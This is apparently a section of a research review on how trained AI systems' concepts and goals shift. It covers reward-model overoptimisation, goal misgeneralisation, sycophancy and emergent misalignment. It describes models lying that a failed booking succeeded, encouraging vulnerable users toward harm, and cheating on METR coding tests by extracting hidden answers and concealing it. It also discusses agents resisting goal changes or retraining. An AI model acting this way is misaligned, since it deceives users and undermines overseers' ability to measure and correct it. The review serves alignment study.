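Changes like these last only as long as the conversation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks at lasting changes by comparing language models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most of its results are for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

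They first mapped where the models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that puts Seattle in France. Then, for each point in the network, they copied the activity from the first run into the second and measured how far this shifted the model's answer from false to true. For Llama, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

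The representation of truth also survived post-training. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activity, learned to separate true statements from false ones in the original Llama. On the post-trained model, it scored within four percentage points of a probe trained directly on that model.

Refusal was different. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests, but only 1% when the researchers removed its refusal direction from its activity. When they instead removed the refusal direction they had found in the original model, it still refused 95%, so its habit of refusing depended on something that post-training had largely created.

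This supports part of Turner's account, in which a network forms its concepts early and later training attaches new behaviour to them. But post-training gave these models little reason to revise how they represent truth, and nothing comparable to the discovery of nuclei. Du and colleagues also found that copying activity from the post-trained model back into the original often failed to change whether the original judged a statement true. Post-training had evidently added representations of facts that the original model couldn't use.

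None of the studies cited here trained a network to pursue something, changed its concept of that thing, and then checked what it pursued. Researchers could do this with a simulated robot that learns to collect blue stones. Once it had learned, they would switch off the rewards, so that training couldn't correct what it collected, and give it a sensor that reveals two sorts of blue stone, one of which crumbles within a day. They would let the robot keep learning to predict its surroundings, then check whether its representation of the stones had split and which sort it collected.

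### The robot that learns it is software

Turner's agent may also have to revise its concept of itself, as in the last of his five open questions, where the robot discovers that it is a program running on a server farm.

His finished agent has several diamond shards. Two of them, for seeing diamonds and being near them, depend on where the agent is, while the shards for acquiring and producing diamonds don't. Suppose the robot's body is in a warehouse and its program runs on servers in three distant cities. If "near me" means near the body, the robot can carry on as before. If it means near the place where the thinking happens, the robot should ship its diamonds to the data centres. If it means near any camera the program can use, one camera in a diamond mine would be enough, and the robot wouldn't have to move any diamonds. The agent might also decide that a program isn't anywhere, in which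 case "near me" would no longer refer to anything.

The robot's past rewards all came when its body was beside a diamond, which is consistent with a goal about either the body or the camera. The robot may also have assumed that its thinking happened inside its body, and could now conclude that it had never been near a diamond.

People meet milder versions of this. A grandmother who wants to be near her grandchildren may never have had to distinguish living in their town from seeing them every day until they move abroad and start video calling her. Then she has to work out which of the two she wanted, and may find that it was partly something else, such as being there when one of them falls over.

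If the robot learned the truth while training continued, more rewards for bringing its body to diamonds could teach it which meaning to keep. But Turner's plan keeps the robot ignorant of its training at first, and once it understands its training, it may resist changes to its goals. The trainers would have to tell the robot what it is at some point in between.

Turner thought more thinking would answer this question, while one commenter counted it among the two hardest of his five. In Turner's own story, a failure might do little damage, because the shard for acquiring diamonds is the strongest and works in most situations. A failure would matter much more for a robot whose main goal was to stay close to its owner.

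Language models raise a similar question about what "I" refers to. When a model writes the word, it could mean the weights, which serve many conversations at once, the current conversation, or the character the model is playing. If a model tended to protect itself, it would have a reason to resist retraining if "I" meant the weights, and a reason to keep the user talking if "I" meant the conversation. If "I" meant the character, the model could accept replacement by a different network that played the same character.

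The evidence is thin. After the chakra role-play, Gemma did much worse on questions about its own identity, such as whether it is a large language model. So a conversation can change a model's answers about itself, but none of the studies cited here tested which of the three readings, if any, guides what a model does.

### What would hold the concept in place?

Turner expects rewards to keep the diamond concept in use, so that the goal and the world model develop together. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* pointed out that this is in effect a claim about changes of world model, and a very significant one if true. Another worried that the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping a drift towards stranger and more effective concepts. Turner agreed that this was possible.

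If so, the protection would start late. A robot can't decide to keep a concept until it can examine its own concepts, and by then its concept of "diamond" may already have changed. For example, the concept might have widened to include cubic zirconia, a common diamond substitute, because the two behave alike in every maze the robot has solved. The robot would then protect the wider concept.

The concept could also survive but have less influence on behaviour. Another reader of Turner's plan thought the robot would keep its diamond concept because it helps to predict the world, whatever the rewards. He worried that training might build a separate maze-solving routine that ignores diamonds, because that could be easier than extending the diamond shard. If each new skill took away 1% of the diamond shard's remaining influence, the shard would have about 5% of its original influence after 300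 skills, though the robot would still recognise diamonds perfectly well.

Turner replied that the shard's loss of influence is a matter of degree, and that people who take up a new hobby don't lose their other values. But people who take up chess usually still see their children every day. During training, his robot also finds a diamond at the end of every task, so the comparison is fair only for that period.

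## What happens when a learned concept is pushed to its extreme?

Turner's robot learned its diamond concept from ordinary stones. If it keeps that concept and the concept continues to guide its behaviour, a much more capable version of the robot could choose among objects that nobody has ever made, and it might favour whichever fits the concept best. Nobody can run that experiment yet, but researchers can run a small version by taking a concept from a trained network and having a computer search for the input that fits it best.

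### Searching over pictures

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and gives each label a score. During training, an algorithm works out which way to adjust each weight to make the scores more accurate. Davis (2024) explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that the same calculation works on the picture. An engineer can freeze the weights, pick a label, and adjust every pixel in the direction that raises that label's score.

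If the engineer starts from a photograph and makes only tiny changes, the result is an *adversarial example*, a picture that looks normal to people but that the network labels as something else, often with high confidence. Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so if changing each one moved the score by a thousandth, all the changes together would move it by about 150.

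*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (Fort, 2024) traces the discovery of these attacks to two papers by Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues about ten years earlier. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of a cat that a network labels as guacamole. He grants that this mistake threatens no one, but thinks it points to something fundamental about all learned models.

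*Activation maximisation* usually starts from random noise and alters the image to raise a network's score for one label, or the activity of one unit inside the network. The result needn't resemble any photograph. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used such searches to make pictures that a network labelled with almost complete confidence. Many looked like television static, and one "school bus" was a pattern of yellow and black stripes. Like the molecular smiley face, the stripes fit the learned concept without being the intended thing. The same year, Google engineers who used this kind of search to generate dumbbells got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, presumably because the training photographs often showed somebody lifting them.

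The search method also affects the result. A commenter on Fort's post notes that some methods force the search to use large-scale structure, and that without this it tends to produce textured noise. So a recognisable picture is only weak evidence that the network's concept resembles ours, since the method may have ruled out the strange pictures in advance.

Davis describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that makes the networks' errors look less foolish. Suppose researchers alter photographs of birds, in ways people can't see, until a network labels them as bicycles, and do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. They then train a new network on the altered pictures with these wrong labels. The new network does well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, so the patterns that people can't see must be real signs of birds and bicycles. As with the eleven examples of smiles,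 nothing in the labels favours the signs people use.

Ordinary testing can miss such errors. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two nested spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, it classified ten million new points without a mistake. But the boundary it learned between them was a stretched sphere that in most directions lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so it would misclassify some points. Those points were too rare to turn up in random tests, but a deliberate search could find them directly.

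### Training against the search

Engineers can build the search into training, a method called *adversarial training*. For each training picture, an algorithm looks for the small change that most misleads the network, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. Afterwards, a search had to make much larger changes to fool the network, and many of these made sense to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

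Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tried something similar with photographs. On their scale, two typical photographs differ by about 130. They trained networks to withstand changes of up to 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would alter the networks' labels. These changes also affected what people reported seeing when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks' boundaries between categories were close enough to people's for the same changes to work on both.

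Davis uses this result to revisit an exchange from 2018. Yudkowsky had predicted that learned functions would keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look normal but break the intended labelling, and that more computing power wouldn't remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly takes more network capacity and data than classifying most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis, who claims no expertise, thinks the evidence now favours Christiano, though it may be too early to decide.

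There are good reasons to be cautious about defences against adversarial examples. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reduced the accuracy of a defence published at a leading security conference to 0% by changing one line of its test code. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raised a deeper problem. Adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make, and it assumes that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. Neither the list nor the assumption is available when judging possible futures in which the search can alter anything. The trainers could ask people to judge each future, but people may have squiggles too, as Gaziv's pictures suggest.

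### Higher scores, worse answers

The reward models that companies use to train language models are also learned concepts, in this case of a good answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model for too long. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and called its scores the gold scores. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

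They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, the quantity de Blanc used to compare world models. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores:

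best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. It also assumes that the proxy's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of *d*, although the real scores weren't exactly linear.

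| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The answers are best when chosen from about 150 candidates, and those chosen from 60,000 are worse than those chosen from ten. An engineer who could see only the proxy score would think the answers kept improving. If the formula held that far, choosing from 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one. The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and then falls, but it falls more gently because log *d* grows more slowly than *d*.

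Random errors in the proxy wouldn't produce this fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then 2 points better on average, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points better. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The fall is the part of the curve that matters for molecular smiley faces, because they also depend on a concept that fails outside the examples it was learned from.

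One of the questions Gao and colleagues used was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model choosing from ten answers picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy scored that answer nearly four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it far lower. Choosing from 30,000, the proxy picked a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it too seems to score some answers oddly. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between the labels and what people really want.

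### Newer measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

A more accurate judge can be worse for training other models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges to train other models to write stories, with a larger model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the better story-writing model.

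Training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%. The writer trained by this judge reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like chess ratings, but fell to 501 by step 460, when a writer trained by the untrained version of the same judge was at 542. Raychev and colleagues point out that it matters where a judge disagrees with the gold model as well as how often. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so the comparison between them isn't clean, and a follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

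More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this relationship were exactly proportional, doubling the improvement achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and by that rule a million would be enough. Their theory also implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

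Trainers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the proxy on them, much as Hibbard wanted his machine to keep relearning what happiness was. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline, but that the gains shrink with each round.

### Would an agent fool itself?

In all these experiments, somebody set up a search against a network. People disagree about whether an agent would search against its own goal in the same way. The pessimistic argument is that any learned concept has bizarre extremes, which a strong enough optimiser will find. Davis writes that a function that is right about nearly all natural inputs isn't safe if it drives "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

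Turner thinks this misdescribes what it is to want something. An agent that wants diamonds uses its diamond concept to think about diamonds, and has no reason to look for inputs that fool the concept. Similarly, someone who wants to see their friends doesn't plan to be deceived into thinking they have, even if the deception would be perfect, because by their present values that would be a plan for not seeing their friends. Turner says his liking for candy is part of how he makes decisions, so "maximize my candy-value" makes no sense as an instruction. He also doubts that a human brain contains any formula for value that would survive unlimited optimisation, and people manage to value things without one.

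The reply is that a search can reach such inputs without anyone intending it, as best-of-n did when it picked the tornado. An agent that imagines many plans, rates each one with its diamond concept and carries out the highest-rated is doing best-of-n on plans. Suppose the concept misjudges one plan in a million and rates it above every sound plan. An agent that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of meeting such a plan. An agent that considers ten million will almost certainly meet one and choose it.

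Turner's reply works when the agent can tell that something is wrong. If a plan involves hanging photographs of diamonds in front of its camera, the agent can predict that the plan will produce no diamonds and reject it. This covers much of what this report calls taking the sign for the thing. The reply helps less when the concept's boundary is wrong. If the agent's concept of diamond also covers some glittering lattice that no jeweller would accept, a plan to make the lattice looks to the agent like a plan to make diamonds, and it has no deception to notice. The outcome then depends on how many unusual plans the agent considers and whether anything besides the diamond concept affects its choice. Turner's agent mostly relies on what worked before, so it would consider fewer unusual plans than a pure maximizer.

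### Are small errors fatal?

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a goal missing one component could produce a future with almost no worth. An AI that valued good experiences but not variety might fill the universe with copies of the single best experience. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). A slightly wrong utility function may agree with the right one about familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger set of options, where the two no longer agree. The option the wrong function ranks highest may therefore be no better than a random one.

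Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small error. Leaving out variety altogether is a mistake a programmer might make when writing a formula. Davis also cites Grace and notes that image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces. Learned concepts are more likely to go wrong in unfamiliar cases, and the experiments on reward models suggest that the damage there can be gradual, at least over the range researchers have measured.

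Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument would also apply to other people's values. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. If small differences in values are always fatal, most people are paperclip maximizers from each other's point of view, and so is your future self after a book changes your mind a little. People might converge with enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

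This suggests that the fault may lie in giving any single set of values unlimited power. It doesn't refute the argument, since no human has ever had that kind of power, and perhaps nobody's values would survive it. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* formalises the question by defining an agent's values as catastrophic, to a given degree, if growing optimising power eventually pushes human value below a set level and keeps it there, whatever the optimiser. The measured curves can't show that values are catastrophic in this sense, because they stop at a finite amount of optimisation.

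In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws matter in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, but argues that people don't need to build such systems.

### Which systems search against a fixed scorer?

Best-of-n is the simplest case of searching for answers that a fixed model scores highly, and designers can limit the search by keeping *n* small. Beam search is similar, but it keeps several partly written answers and extends the best-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model is also a search of this kind. The finished model no longer uses the scorer, but the search shaped its behavior, which is one way a chatbot can learn to flatter. Constitutional AI's second stage works the same way as long as its reward model stays fixed.

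A language model that has only learned to predict text produces likely continuations and doesn't search for the highest-rated one. Similarly, an image generator asked for a school bus produces something close to a typical one. A search for the picture that a classifier scores highest as a school bus can instead end in yellow and black stripes, even though the generator and the classifier both learned from photographs.

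The closest design to the smiley-face AI is a planning agent that predicts possible futures, rates them with a fixed, learned value function, and acts on the best. Its search continues after training and gets stronger whenever the agent's computer improves. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early, and stopping near the peak in the gold score would preserve most of the benefit. But they could find the peak only because they had gold scores. To find it for a planning agent, designers would need people to judge the agent's plans, including some too strange for anyone to judge well.

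## Have trained systems learned goals that only resemble the intended one?

Soares predicted that a robot trained to approach diamonds would pick up similar goals, such as a liking for glittering things. Something like this had already happened in the video game CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

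This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. But going right led to the coin in every training level, so both goals earned the same reward, just as two rules for smiles fit the same eleven labelled examples.

An average score can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent can run into a coin by accident on its way somewhere else. The trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and when it missed the coin, it kept running right.

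Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The failure was harder to fix in a maze, where they trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within an area near the corner during training, the agent still used location as a guide until the area was quite large.

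### Competent at the wrong thing

The table shows more experiments of this kind. The first two are from the same researchers. The other three are from *Goal Misgeneralization*, in which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
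| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Games of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Games of 200 steps, with the monsters often destroyed early | Kept collecting shields, which were no longer of use |
| Visit coloured spheres in a hidden order | A partner that often shows the right order | A partner that goes in the wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |
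| Work out sums, asking for any unknown values | Ten examples with two unknowns each | Sums with no unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

The sphere-visiting agent illustrates why these systems count as competent. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it lost its abilities, got stuck near the top of the map and scored about zero. When they gave it a misleading partner instead, it moved skilfully around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have noticed its mistake, because its input included its past rewards.

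They therefore define goal misgeneralisation as a case where a system can still do the intended task, perhaps after a little retuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The network doesn't have to represent that goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues have a more formal test. They ask whether a system's path is more probable if it came from an *agent*, which pursues some reward, or from a *device*, which follows a fixed rule without any goal. On a small grid, a path that led to the goal's former location got a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route got about 7%. The test can work, but the researchers constructed these paths by hand, and their devices could react only to the square in front of them. A more complex fixed rule might also have explained the first path. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*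 (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low a reward has to be to count as a failure.

### A goal or a habit?

Training rewarded the CoinRun agent for getting coins, but it learned to go to the end of the level. It may have a substitute goal, or it may just have a habit of running right and dodging obstacles, which would produce nearly the same behaviour. To investigate, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, whereas an agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there.

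The network also contained a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic and the part of the network that chose the actions had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, and neither is obviously the agent's goal.

The yellow gem looks more like a case of a wrong boundary, since the agent seems to have learned to pursue yellow things in general. The keys are a clearer case of a substitute goal, because that agent pursued a means as an end. It sometimes ignored the remaining chests and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This resembles Petersen's AI staring at photographs of paperclips, although the network may have been unable to tell a key in the maze from a picture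 of one it had already collected.

The sphere-visiting agent learned to follow its partner rather than the right order, because the partner's path had been good evidence of that order. Another, simpler explanation is that its developers had also trained it to predict where the partner was, which may have made following the partner easy to learn. The language model that asked "What's 6?" had just read ten examples in which a question always came first. Such a model will tend to ask a question first, and that tendency is a goal only in a loose sense.

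*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) suggests that some of these agents have preferences that fit together, rather than a set of unconnected reflexes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave each object a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often an agent will choose one object over the other. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and a ring over a plus sign 73% of the time, it should choose the cross over the plus sign about 88% of the time.

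Scores fitted to three-quarters of the agents' choices correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents to rank objects consistently. The ranking still doesn't show that the agents wanted the objects, since a reflex to approach some shapes more strongly than others could produce the same figures.

Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on two goals, one after the other. Preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a shape or colour, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. This gives some support to Turner, whose plan for the diamond robot needs early lessons to last. But these agents were small networks in eight-by-eight mazes, and his critic's doubt was about very large networks. The agents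 also generally went by shape more than colour, unlike the agent with the yellow gem, so there is little reason to expect a simple rule for which feature a network will learn.

Language models can learn to rely on position too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned a habit of favouring that position, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of question it had never trained on.

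Most of these cases can't show how common the problem is, because researchers designed them to produce it. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples this way.

### A button for approval

Turner asked what would happen to a robot if a person pressed a reward button whenever it made them smile. ChatGPT users have had a similar button for years, the thumbs-up they can give an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the update had supported users' delusions and destructive ideas.

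According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.5 to 5.4. If they count for more than a third, the flattering answer wins, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

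OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery before the release. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. It had therefore relied on people's approval both to train the model and to check the result, much as the tank detector was tested on photographs with the same flaw as those used to train it. The problem became clear after OpenAI watched the public use the update for two days.

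The reward used approval as a stand-in for help, but it is less clear whether the model itself came to want approval. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A simpler account is that training made agreeable answers more likely because they had scored well, and the model had no aim beyond writing the next answer. OpenAI reduced much of the harm within a day by changing the model's standing instructions, which fits a shallow habit better than a settled desire for approval, though a model that wanted approval might follow instructions too.

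Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on the same kind of signal can produce behavior much worse than flattery. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users. They repeatedly collected conversations, labeled which ones the simulated users liked or disliked, and trained the model on those labels.

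In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. When the model admitted the error, users tended to rate it badly. After training, it claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them to give in.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints about their character and treated everyone else properly. This behaviour earns the most reward. Out of 100 users, a model that always gives sound advice pleases 98 and one that always gives harmful encouragement pleases two, while a model that distinguishes between the users can please all 100.

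Williams and colleagues found the behaviour because they could check what had happened to each booking and had another model judge conversations like those used in training. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and they never showed one when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harm but improved the test results. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and instead discouraged people from booking.

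A model that encourages only gullible users may be pursuing approval, or it may have learned a conditional habit, such as "encourage people who seem dependent", that would earn the same rewards. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified the harm as being for the user's own good, and often expressed a willingness to deceive. The researchers don't infer intent from this, because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. They didn't test real users, but they expect that even a small minority who reward bad behaviour would be enough to produce it.

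### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In both approval cases, people could have recognised in advance that the reward was flawed. *Emergent misalignment* is harder to foresee, because training on one narrow task changes how a model behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers containing security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

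Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also led to broader misconduct. A reward is only a number and carries far less detail than thousands of written examples, so the misconduct probably drew on something the model already had.

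To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the feature that stood out responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, including villains in fiction. Increasing it in the original model produced malicious answers, and reducing it in the retrained models suppressed them.

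In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues have since found similar features in four open models. By adjusting single features, they made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The model's behavior is better described by a changed goal than by a changed concept of good advice. If the concept had changed, the model would now regard bank robbery as a sensible way to earn money. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code, far too few to teach it again what good conduct is. The training seems to change which character the model plays, and with it a whole set of aims. *Emergent Misalignment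 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that the training draws on a character already in the model. Of the five kinds, this is closest to a substitute goal. "Give bad car advice" and "behave like someone who would give bad car advice" lead to the same answers in training, but to different ones when the user asks about money.

The simplest rival explanation is that the model learned to give bad answers to everything. Robbing a bank fits that rule, as do many of the other test answers, but the rule explains less well why some models that write out their reasoning referred to themselves as having a "bad boy persona". The effect also varies between questions in a way that a uniform rule of answering badly wouldn't lead one to expect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular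 questions would be from the model's activity before the bad training.

Some of the evidence may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did produce misalignment, but that small features of the data had a large influence. The models at first seemed to recover almost immediately, but this depended largely on the lengths of the answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. So the speed of OpenAI's repair is weaker evidence than it looks, although the experiments that adjusted a single feature don't depend on that speed.

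Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious, so a flawed reward in ordinary training may have narrower effects than training on deliberately bad advice.

### Eleven hours or 270

A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it with over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted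 code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The table compares this with two alternatives. Its first example is an invented set of ten 16-hour tasks, of which a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | About 11.3 hours |
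| Left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

In the invented example, the same ten results give a time horizon below, at or above 16 hours. For the real model, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. The middle one has an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Other evidence led METR to think that the model was not far more capable than its rivals, so the highest figure almost certainly measures something other than skill at software.

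Passing a test is a sign that a program works, but here programs passed without working. That is enough for METR's measurement, but it doesn't establish what the model was pursuing. If training rewarded the model for passing tests, it may have learned to aim at passing them rather than at writing programs that work. But METR was mainly testing ability, and it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the cheating could therefore come from a model that treats any way of passing as permitted. That explanation is harder to defend for other incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to conceal what it had done.

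METR was somewhat reassured that this misconduct was easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

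## Can anyone tell whether a trained network tracks the diamond or only the picture of it?

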